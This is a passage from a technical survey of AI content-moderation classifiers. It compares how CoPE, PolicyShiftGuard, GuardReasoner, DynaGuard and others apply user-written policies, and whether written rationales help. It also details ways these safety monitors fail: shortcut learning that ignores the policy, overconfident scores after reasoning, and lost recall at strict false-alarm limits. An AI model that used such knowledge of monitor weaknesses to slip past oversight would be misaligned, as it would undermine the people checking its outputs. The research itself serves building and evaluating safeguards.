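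*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines a related decision, whether a model answers or refuses a request. Turning thinking on left the decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. It also did not improve the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These percentages may not carry over to moderation, where a model applies a policy to someone else's text. A similar count of unchanged verdicts would still be useful for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose F1 on the unseen policies was almost identical at low and medium effort. The extra reasoning could have changed hardly any verdicts, or it could have corrected about as many as it made wrong.

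## CoPE: learning to follow policies without writing rationales

gpt-oss-safeguard often generates hundreds of tokens before its verdict. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter classifier from the company Zentropi, generates a single token: "1" if the text violates the policy and "0" if it doesn't. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, report that it labels posts at least as accurately as GPT-4o, which makes it the strongest case so far for classifiers that never write rationales. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, which develops CoPE commercially, and the other four were at Stanford.

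### One post, contradictory labels

A classifier trained on a single policy can get every training label right without using the policy, because it only has to learn which posts are violations. Contradictory Example Training prevents this by giving the same post different labels under different policies.

A fictional example has three hate-speech policies. The narrow policy prohibits only calls for violence. The broad policy also prohibits backhanded compliments about nationality or age. The third is the broad policy without any mention of age.

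| Post | Narrow | Broad | Broad without age |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You speak so well for someone from Poland" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "You type so fast for a 70-year-old" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that has memorised "the first post is harmful" answers 1 every time and is wrong under the narrow policy. If it has memorised that the post is harmless, it is wrong under the broad one. In general, suppose that a share $a$ of the training policies prohibits a post. A model that ignores the policy must give the post the same probability $q$ of being a violation each time, so its average loss is

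$$-a \log q - (1-a)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = a$. If half the policies prohibit a post, a model that ignores the policy can't get the loss on that post below log 2, about 0.69, or be right more than half the time. A model that reads the policy can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes the model to read it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues built such data for hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each area, they wrote a moderately strict seed policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some areas, they then made three to five small changes to each policy, such as removing one protected group, which produced 15 to 25 policies per area. The training set has about 60,000 labels, according to the model card *CoPE-A*.

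The small changes are essential because varying the level of strictness still allows another shortcut. A model could estimate how severe a post is and how strict the policy sounds, then compare the two without understanding any definition. This would give the right answers in the first two columns of the table but fail in the third, where two equally mild posts get different labels because the policy no longer mentions age.

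Contradictory examples don't require a label-only classifier. *SingGuard* (2026) also relabels the same content under edited policies, turning some unsafe examples safe and some safe ones unsafe, but its classifier can reason before giving a final verdict.

### Binocular Labeling

The training works only if each policy clearly determines the label. Given a vague ban on "offensive content", a model could fall back on general ideas of what people find offensive. Binocular Labeling detects unclear wording by applying two versions of the same policy to the same posts:

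1. The researchers write a policy, and Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4 to reason in several passes, labels the posts under each version.
3. The researchers read the posts on which the labels differ and decide which label fits the policy better. They also read SafetyKit's explanations and revise unclear passages.
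4. They repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

Suppose each version flags 100 of 1,000 posts, and 90 of these are the same. The F1 is then 2 × 90 / (100 + 100), or 0.9. The researchers read only the 20 posts on which the versions differ, which saves a lot of work but leaves the other 980 unchecked. If SafetyKit misreads both versions in the same way, the error enters the training data. The procedure measures how consistently one tool labels posts under the two versions, although Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement between people.

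Like DynaGuard's label-only version, CoPE still depends on written reasoning, because the model that labelled its training data wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers also avoided rules that require judging an author's intentions or whether a claim is true. The remaining rules should need less inference, so rationales should help less with them.

### Testing on new variants of familiar policies

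Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on randomly selected posts and policy variants held out from training. CoPE had trained on other policies in the same seven areas, and a test policy might differ from a training policy by a single protected group. The results therefore show how well CoPE handles new definitions in familiar subjects, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle rules like the shop's.

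The paper describes an evaluation in all seven areas but gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales. The table shows F1 for the other five. All the data are internal except Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
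| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

On Ethos, the two fixed-taxonomy classifiers came within two points of CoPE, so a classifier can evidently do well on that test while making little use of the policy. The internal tests are more demanding, but they favour CoPE because the same team wrote the policies and produced the labels for both training and testing. This may partly explain GPT-4o's harassment score. It caught only 17% of the violations and raised no false alarms, as one would expect from a model using a narrower definition of harassment than the labellers did.

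None of the baselines is a reasoning model, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report prompting any of them to write a rationale. They also didn't test an otherwise identical CoPE with rationales. The results therefore show that a classifier can do well without rationales, but not whether adding them would help. The evaluation also includes no version trained without the contradictory examples, so it doesn't measure how much those examples contribute. The researchers plan to add explanations later, mainly so that moderators and users can understand decisions.

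CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds per text on an A100 GPU. The paper gives no times for the other models. It states that a classifier slower than 100 milliseconds can't filter content in real time, so CoPE may not meet that standard.

### CoPE against models that reason

A second version, CoPE-B, allows a comparison with models that write rationales. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (2026) reports results in all seven areas, on policies whose texts were not used in training. The last column below leaves out toxicity.

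| Model | Reasons first | Average F1 | Average without toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B | No | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CoPE-A (the 9-billion-parameter model) | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4, CoPE-B's base model | No | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 0.75 | 0.77 |

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 in the overall average comes entirely from the toxicity test, which the CoPE researchers define narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation. The published recall figures suggest that this test contains about 33 violations. GPT-5.4 caught all of them but raised about 47 false alarms, while CoPE-B missed about five and raised about nine. The lead therefore depends on a few dozen posts.

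CoPE's developers argue in Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* that even the most advanced models tend to classify in line with their own safety training, whatever the policy. GPT-5.4's false alarms fit that explanation. If it is right, reasoning did not overcome the tendency. But CoPE-B may also have learned the labellers' conventions, which GPT-5.4 had to infer from the policy. An independent test would help, but ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, notes that reliable benchmarks for classifiers with user-written policies are still lacking.

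Even if its figures are accurate, the table compares different models with different training. But the same card also reports results for individual models at two levels of reasoning effort. The average F1 of gpt-oss-120b was 0.73 at low effort and 0.75 at the default setting, while gpt-oss-20b scored 0.72 at both.

### SafeEditBench: five policies for the same images

Two image studies from 2026 test more directly whether a verdict changes with the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., 2026) introduced SafeEditBench, which applies five policies to about 60 pairs of images. Each pairs a harmful image with a copy in which an image-editing model changed only the harmful detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

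Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, wrote the policies, and people labelled every image under each one. The policies range from L1, under which all the images are safe, to L5, under which 59% are unsafe. L2 allows sexually suggestive images, whereas L5 prohibits any picture of a kiss.

Piao and colleagues trained each copy of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one policy and tested it on all five policies. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The table shows accuracy for L1, which has no violations, and F1 for the others.

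| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| GRPO on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Fine-tuning on L1 alone produced a model that called every image safe. "Safe" is always the right answer under L1, so a model can answer correctly without using the policy text. Contradictory Example Training should prevent this failure.

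Piao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces such overfitting. GRPO lowered scores on other policies less than fine-tuning did, but the model also learned less about the policy it was trained on, gaining 2.6 points on L5 compared with 14 from fine-tuning. Their best model on this benchmark, trained with GRPO on similar edited pairs, scored 49.4 overall, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.7 without additional training. The researchers encouraged their models to justify verdicts but did not compare versions with and without rationales.

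### PolicyShiftBench: counting correct reversals

SafeEditBench scores each policy separately, so a model can earn points while giving an image the same verdict under every policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark with a score that prevents this.

It contains 2,000 test cases built from 265 images. Each case combines an image with seven policies, one for each risk category, such as nudity, privacy or cultural sensitivity. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows alcohol, and a fixed formula computed the label from the majority answers. The policy for halal and kosher communities blocks images that show pork or alcohol, while the policy for a mainly Hindu audience allows both but blocks beef. A photo of a glass of wine therefore violates the first policy and complies with the second.

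The Policy Shift Score, or PSS, counts how often a model handles such reversals correctly. For image $x$ and risk category $c$, let $F_{x,c}$ be the set of all pairs of cases with opposite correct verdicts. With $y$ for the correct verdict, $\hat{y}$ for the model's and $G$ for the set of image-category groups that contain at least one such pair,

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{(x,c) \in G} \frac{1}{|F_{x,c}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in F_{x,c}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j]$$

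A pair counts only if both verdicts are right. Suppose two policies prohibit a photo and two allow it, which makes four pairs with one policy of each kind. A model that gets three of the four verdicts right gets only two pairs right. A model that always blocks the photo scores zero.

The same model would have an F1 of 67 on this benchmark, because half the cases are violations. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close on one half of the test, with an F1 of 65.9 and a PSS of 2.0.

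The benchmark has two splits of 1,000 cases each. The Adaptive split pairs new images with 16 policies that also appear in the training data. The Shift split uses 12 held-out policies, which have new definitions but belong to the same seven risk categories.

| Model | F1, seen policies | PSS, seen policies | F1, held-out policies | PSS, held-out policies | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
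| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 61.5 | 10.8 | 54.2 | 10.2 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 0.16 |

GuardReasoner-VL, an image classifier that writes rationales, had a fairly good F1 but rarely reversed its verdict correctly. PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL, outputs only a verdict and the number of the violated category. It had the highest PSS on both splits, although Gemini 3 Flash had a higher F1 on the held-out policies. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels were right 88% to 90% of the time.

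PolicyShiftGuard learned in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, with the policies in random order. The second used 1,908 pairs in which the same image violates one set of policies and complies with another. For each pair, an extra loss term compares the model's scores for "violation", $s^+$ under the prohibiting policies and $s^-$ under the permitting ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\left(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

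The term reaches zero only once the first score exceeds the second by a margin $m$. Training on the same pairs without the term lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2, while training with it raised the average to 76.9. Contradictory examples alone therefore did not help at this stage, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting them with CoPE's results.

### Rationales on the same images

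Song and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models with and without rationales by turning thinking mode on and off. They did not train either model on the benchmark's policies. The scores are averages over both splits.

| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | F1 | PSS | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 52.3 | 47.4 | 4.4 | 0.09 |
| | On | 62.8 | 31.6 | 17.8 | 20.3 |
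| Qwen3.5-35B | Off | 60.2 | 48.1 | 18.6 | 0.12 |
| | On | 67.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 13.1 |

Thinking raised the PSS of both models by more than 11 points. The smaller model's results should be read with caution, because its accuracy and F1 with thinking on are incompatible on a test where half of the cases are violations, probably because the scores leave out some unusable answers. This problem affects the larger model's figures only slightly, if at all, and that model improved on every measure. Thinking did help the larger model follow changing policies, but it took about 110 times as long.

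Rationales mostly had the opposite effect in models trained for the task. Song and colleagues prepared a second version of the same 3,000 examples for the first stage of training, with a short rationale before each verdict.

| Model | Answer | F1, seen policies | PSS, seen policies | F1, held-out policies | PSS, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Rationale, verdict | 73.5 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 41.9 |
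| | Verdict | 85.2 | 76.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| 7B | Rationale, verdict | 78.2 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 41.4 |
| | Verdict | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |

The label-only models were clearly better on seen policies. The evidence is weaker for held-out policies, where the 7B model was more accurate without rationales (67.2% against 63.0%) but the 3B model was slightly more accurate with them (61.5% against 60.7%). Both label-only models still had a higher PSS on held-out policies.

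This comparison is much better controlled than any in the CoPE paper, because the examples were the same. It still can't separate the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them, since nobody ran the rationale-trained models in label-only mode. After the second stage, the gap in average F1 grew to 12.3 points for the 7B model, but by then the version with rationales had gone through reinforcement learning, while the other had used the pair loss.

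The design of the rationales may explain part of the loss. The model that wrote them had the correct answer and the relevant one of the seven risk categories, and it described the image, the policy and the decision in three sentences. A classifier that imitates this style has to choose a category before comparing the image with the other six policies. If it chooses the wrong one, the rationale leads it away from the violation. Rationales that went through all seven policies might have worked better.

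These results fit a possible explanation for DynaGuard's results, that training on varied policies can replace written reasoning. As on DynaBench, rationales helped a Qwen model without this training but brought no overall gain to models that had it.

Such training has limits. One held-out privacy policy, for a service that verifies identities, blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on only 15.3% of the privacy cases in the Shift split, compared with 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard-7B's training data prohibit identity documents, so nothing there contradicted the shortcut "identity document means violation". Thinking helped little with these cases, raising Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy only from 13.3% to 19.1%.

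## Reasoning's Razor: accuracy and recall when false alarms must be rare

Most of the comparisons so far score a classifier's verdicts at its default threshold. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms has to raise that threshold, and rationales can then have a different effect. Na found a large gap at a false positive rate of 1%, but the classifiers differed in size and architecture. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with and without rationales. Rationales usually raised accuracy, but in every comparison they lowered average recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

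### Models and tasks

The Apple study covers two tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. The study measures this on nine test sets of general harm. In hallucination detection, the model reads a question, a reference passage and an answer, and decides whether the passage supports the answer.

The researchers tested eight models without further training. Five were ordinary language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which wrote a rationale when the prompt asked for one. The other three, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reason by default, so the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section to get an immediate verdict.

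They also tested three fine-tuned classifiers. For safety, they trained Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data. For hallucinations, they used Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, which were already trained to reason. The paper describes only one training run for the safety classifier, on examples with rationales, so both modes appear to use the same weights. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of writing a rationale before the verdict, though it may favour rationale mode, which matches the training examples.

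### From a verdict to a score

To get a score, the researchers supplied the beginning of the model's final answer, up to the point where the label belongs. They then read the probabilities of the two possible labels and normalized them:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Unsafe})}{P(\text{Unsafe}) + P(\text{Safe})}$$

In rationale mode, the researchers took these probabilities once the model had finished its rationale. The classifier flags a text if $s$ is at least $t$, the threshold, which is 0.5 by default. For a maximum false positive rate $\alpha$, the study reports the highest recall that any permitted threshold achieves:

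$$\text{Recall at } \alpha = \max_{t:\,\text{FPR}(t)\le\alpha} \text{Recall}(t)$$

The rationale-mode score comes from a single rationale, so it may not reflect uncertainty about which rationale the model will write. Suppose seven in ten of a model's possible rationales would lead to "unsafe" and three to "safe", each with near certainty. The overall probability of "unsafe" is then about 0.7, but every individual score is close to 0 or 1.

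### False alarms at the default threshold

At the default threshold, the fine-tuned safety classifier in rationale mode caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Lynx-8B caught 82.9% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 17.3% of supported answers. The 15.3% is an average of rates that ranged from 6.7% on ToxicChat to 44.1% on HarmBench.

Suppose a service checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. At its average rates, the safety classifier would catch 77 of the unsafe messages and raise about 1,515 false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, it would raise 99 false alarms but catch only 14 unsafe messages. In label-only mode, it would catch 40 at the same rate.

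The paper gives no corresponding label-only rates for these classifiers, so the 15.3% and 17.3% don't show that rationales cause false alarms. In the version published in 2026, Chegini and colleagues give counts for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning. On the safety tests, this model flagged fewer safe and unsafe texts in rationale mode than in label-only mode. It wrongly flagged 453 of 8,474 safe texts, down from 1,095, and caught 2,901 of 5,548 unsafe texts, down from 3,854.

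### Recall at stricter limits

The table gives average recall in percent at each maximum false positive rate, first with a rationale and then in label-only mode.

| Model | 1% | 3% | 5% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 13.8 / 40.0 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 46.0 / 62.6 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 / 31.8 | 44.2 / 49.3 | 55.1 / 57.4 | 74.3 / 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1 / 36.1 | 44.9 / 54.4 | 57.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 78.1 |
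| QwQ-32B | 8.1 / 31.7 | 27.3 / 52.2 | 40.2 / 59.1 | – |
| **Hallucination** | | | | |
| Lynx-8B | 35.4 / 46.5 | 53.0 / 53.8 | 60.5 / 59.0 | 77.9 / 71.6 |
| Lynx-70B | 52.7 / 55.9 | 63.2 / 64.4 | 68.5 / 69.1 | 81.1 / 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.6 / 51.0 | 55.8 / 60.0 | 65.4 / 64.1 | 79.5 / 76.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 39.2 / 51.8 | 62.0 / 61.6 | 69.1 / 65.6 | 84.8 / 77.4 |

The researchers also tried a limit of 0.1% with the fine-tuned safety classifier. Its recall was 3.7% with rationales and 19.8% without.

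Label-only mode had higher average recall at 1% in all 19 of the study's combinations of model and task. The gap was sometimes small, as with Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning. The figures for Lynx-70B are less certain because the paper prints the same recall for it and Lynx-8B on one of the six test sets, probably by mistake.

Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning catches up when more false alarms are acceptable. This holds for hallucinations, where rationale mode led in half of the comparisons at a 5% false-alarm limit and in eight out of ten at 15%. On safety, however, rationale mode never had higher average recall at any reported limit.

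How can rationales raise accuracy on safety without raising recall at any of these limits? The default threshold probably explains much of it. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the fine-tuned classifier had an accuracy of 81.4% with rationales and 66.6% without. But at a false positive rate of 5%, label-only mode still had a recall of 74.9%. About 31% of the texts in this set are violations, so a threshold at that level would give an accuracy of

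$$0.69 \times 0.95 + 0.31 \times 0.749 \approx 0.89$$

or 89%, well above rationale mode at its default. This is an unusually clear case, and a developer would need separate data to choose the threshold. Still, comparing accuracy at 0.5 can make a label-only classifier look worse than it is.

The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on one threshold, supports the same conclusion. It is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random compliant text. On safety, it was higher in label-only mode for seven of nine models. On hallucinations, it was higher with rationales for seven of ten, so rationales often did help the models distinguish right from wrong answers there.

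### An example with ten texts

Suppose a classifier scores five violations and five compliant texts:

| Text | Correct verdict | Label-only score | Rationale-mode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violation | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| B | Violation | 0.88 | 0.996 |
| C | Violation | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| D | Violation | 0.72 | 0.994 |
| E | Violation | 0.41 | 0.995 |
| F | Compliant | 0.66 | 0.998 |
| G | Compliant | 0.58 | 0.004 |
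| H | Compliant | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| I | Compliant | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| J | Compliant | 0.07 | 0.001 |

At a threshold of 0.5, rationale mode is better. It gets nine verdicts right and wrongly flags only F, while label-only mode misses E and wrongly flags F and G.

Now suppose the service can't accept any false alarms. In label-only mode, a threshold of 0.7 leaves F and G unflagged and still catches four of the five violations, a recall of 80%. In rationale mode, the threshold has to exceed 0.998 to leave F unflagged. Only A is then flagged, so recall is 20%.

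Rationale mode fails here because F ranks above four real violations, not because the scores are close to 1. If F had scored 0.993, a threshold of 0.9935 would have separated it from all five violations. As Na points out, recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them over a wider range does not change it.

### Why the scores become extreme

Chegini and colleagues tracked how the scores change by stopping the rationale after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe". In one example, a user asked for a short video script about making money with AI tools. Before the rationale began, Llama-3-8B gave "unsafe" a probability of 9%. The model first described the request as a creative project, and the probability fell to almost zero. Then it wrote that the topic might attract people who are vulnerable to scams, and the probability rose to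 99%. The probability reached 99% even for "Hey, I have a query", after the model wrote that a harmful request might follow.

The researchers then averaged these probabilities over compliant texts that the models had wrongly flagged, and the average rose steadily towards certainty on both tasks. They conclude that reasoning makes the models more confident in their errors, so the errors are hard to tell from correct verdicts.

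The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because they include only texts that ended as false alarms, and any of those that started with a low probability had to rise above 0.5. In the safety counts for Llama-3-8B, rationales turned 63 correctly cleared texts into false alarms but removed 705 false alarms that label-only mode had raised. Rationales seem to push scores towards whichever verdict they support, and evidently don't push compliant texts towards "unsafe" in general.

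*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing a model's rationale with one for the opposite label. The model's answer changed to match, and the new answer's probability was still extremely close to 1. The final probability therefore measures how clearly the rationale supports a label, and is little evidence of whether the label is right. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which tests language models as judges, the verdict that followed written reasoning had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses.

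Na's probe of GuardReasoner's internal state could be consistent with the rising probabilities, even though its average stayed at about 0.67 throughout the rationale. If two thirds of the texts moved from 0.67 to 1 and the rest moved to 0, for example, the average would still be 0.67. The two methods also measure different things, so only running both on the same texts would show whether their results conflict.

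### Confidence stated in words

The researchers also asked QwQ-32B to give a verdict and state its confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated number with the token probability. The table gives average recall on the safety tests at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Score | Label-only mode | Rationale mode |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

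When the model stated its confidence as a number, rationales improved recall, but token probabilities gave better recall in both modes. Stated confidence works badly because a model tends to use only a few values. If it gives 3% of compliant texts the highest confidence that they are unsafe, the only threshold that brings the false positive rate down to 1% is one that flags nothing. This may be why recall with stated confidence was zero on five of the nine test sets in label-only mode and on four in rationale mode.

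The table also shows how much the prompt matters. With the study's standard prompt, QwQ-32B's recall from token probabilities in rationale mode was only 8.1%. It doubled when the prompt also asked for a confidence number, while label-only recall hardly changed.

Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped too. In rationale mode, this raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Label-only mode still generally had higher recall. Asking Llama-3-8B to argue both sides before deciding had a smaller effect. It raised recall on one test set from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% in label-only mode. Changing the capitalization of the labels didn't remove the gap either.

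### Combining the two modes

Averaging the scores from both modes was the most successful remedy. On hallucinations, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 58.0%, compared with 51.8% in label-only mode and 39.2% with rationales. Its accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with rationales alone.

Averaging can work because the rationale sorts the texts into two groups and the label-only score restores an order within each group. Among the ten texts, F averages 0.829 and D averages 0.857, so a threshold of 0.84 flags A, B, C and D but not F. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined score keeps rationale mode's nine correct verdicts.

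The combined score's benefit on safety is doubtful. For the five ordinary language models, it changed recall at 1% by between −3.1 and +1.3 percentage points compared with label-only mode. It also requires a rationale for every text, so label-only mode is the better choice for safety unless the service needs the rationales anyway.

Averaging scores across several rationales might also restore useful differences between them. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses the mean of eight sampled scores to compare chatbot answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, reasoning usually made token probabilities less reliable as estimates of accuracy, but it made agreement between repeated answers more reliable in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

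This may not work for classifiers such as GuardReasoner, whose verdict rarely changes when it writes a new rationale. Most texts would get the same verdict eight times, so the average would again be 0 or 1. Generating eight rationales would also make the classifier much more expensive to run.

### Later tests and calibration methods

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same pattern in the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL. After a rationale, 99.8% of the model's scores were at 0 or 1, and only about a tenth of its recall remained at a false positive rate of 1%. Na's own label-only classifier had more informative scores. Excluding the half of cases with the least confident predictions reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. But the two classifiers have different base models, so this is weaker evidence about rationales than Chegini and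 colleagues' comparison.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a related result for language models that grade other models' answers. It computes each grade as an average of the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities. Grading without written reasoning was more accurate than grading with it in 30 of 40 comparisons.

Some researchers try to correct overconfidence through calibration, which makes scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are violations. The simplest methods rescale every score in the same way, which leaves the order of the texts unchanged and so can't improve recall at a fixed false positive rate. Methods that retrain the model could change the order. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a model to express confidence through the probabilities of two reserved tokens,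 and *CALIBER* (2026) trains it to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. Their experiments cover mathematics, code and question answering, so it is still unknown whether these methods help with moderation.

### Does the result extend to written policies?

The safety tests in *Reasoning's Razor* involve no written policy. The prompt only instructs the model to classify a text as safe or unsafe, so the model has to apply its own standard of harm. Five of the nine test sets also come from the same collections as the fine-tuned classifier's training data. The experiment therefore can't show how rationales affect recall under an unseen policy.

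The hallucination task is closer to applying a policy, because the prompt defines an unsupported answer and supplies the passage to check. Rationales sometimes helped on this task even at the strictest false-alarm limit, 1%. On CovidQA, a set of COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B's recall at that limit was 70.6% with rationales and 26.6% without. The model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold, so it had few false alarms to remove. Rationales might similarly help with rules like the shop's 60-day limit, if the written steps keep false alarms rare at the default threshold.

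The custom-policy benchmarks in earlier sections are mostly too small to test this. If about half of CoSA's 200 prompts are compliant, a 1% limit allows one false alarm. On DynaBench, it allows two or three. A single wrong label can change the result a lot, because a violation mislabelled as compliant counts as a false alarm if it scores high, which forces the threshold up. Kazemi Rad and colleagues' set of 12,291 examples is better suited. They ran DynaGuard-8B on it in both modes and found almost identical F1 scores, but recall at the 1% limit could still differ greatly.

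## Latent Policy Guardrail: does the verdict depend on the policy?

A classifier can reach the right verdict without using the policy it is given. If a customer keeps pressing a chatbot for an exception and the chatbot grants one, "violation" is a good guess whatever the policy is. In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested for this by changing the policy while keeping the text the same. They also built the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), a 4-billion-parameter classifier that replaces the written rationale with a short series of internal vectors.

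### Removing the violated rule

Suppose the shop deletes rule 2, the 60-day limit on returns. The chatbot's approval of the kettle return then breaks no rule, and the correct verdict changes to "safe". Write $p$ for the full policy and $p_{-v}$ for the policy without the violated rules. A classifier that uses the policy should give

$$\hat{y}(p, x) = \text{violation} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(p_{-v}, x) = \text{safe}$$

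Li and colleagues made this change to violations that apparently came from DynaBench, whose policies average 13.8 rules. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% with thinking turned on. DynaGuard-8B, which had trained on thousands of policies, did so in only 36%.

DynaGuard-8B's verdicts depend partly on the policy. When the researchers deleted every rule, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6. DynaGuard-8B apparently flags a text only when the policy contains some rules, but it often still flags the text when the relevant rule is gone. One possible reason is that each of its training dialogues belonged to a single policy, so it could learn what violating dialogues usually look like. CoPE's contradictory labels prevent a model from relying on this pattern.

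The three percentages are hard to compare, because the paper doesn't say which cases they cover. The full-policy F1 scores in this test match those from an altered version of DynaBench. Together with the accuracy on that version, they imply that Qwen3-4B had flagged about 37 violations, Qwen3-4B with thinking about 117, and DynaGuard-8B about 100. The 64% therefore can't be a share of all violations, and probably refers to those the model had flagged at first. In that case, the number of texts with both verdicts right would be:

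| Model | Violations flagged | Changed to "safe" | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | about 37 | 64% | about 24 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | about 117 | 82% | about 96 |
| DynaGuard-8B | about 100 | 36% | about 36 |

On this count, DynaGuard-8B does slightly better than Qwen3-4B without thinking, because it finds many more violations to begin with. The advantage of thinking grows.

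Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies weakened the model's ability to reason about them. To show this, they would have to compare DynaGuard-8B with its base model, Qwen3-8B, or DynaGuard-4B with Qwen3-4B. The published test compares an 8-billion-parameter classifier with a 4-billion-parameter model, so it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from other differences, such as size.

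A verdict that stays at "violation" may also be correct. If the shop also required the chatbot to check the order date before approving a return, the kettle dialogue might still break that rule. The researchers removed every rule that the dataset lists as violated, but a typical policy has 14 rules, so the list may omit some violations.

The test also needs a control in which the researchers remove an irrelevant rule and the verdict should stay the same. Without one, an unstable model can score well by changing its verdict after any edit. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which introduces a system for checking the actions of AI agents, shows why controls matter. Its model gives two separate outputs: a choice between "compliant" and "violation", and a safety verdict. The researchers edited rules about matters such as data storage, then tested 30 actions whose correct label changed and 30 controls whose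 label stayed the same. The safety verdict was right on all 30 changed cases but wrong on six of the controls. The choice between "compliant" and "violation" was right on all the controls but on only 21 of the changed cases. When the limit for keeping data dropped from 90 days to 30, this output still labelled all six newly prohibited actions compliant.

### Reordering the rules

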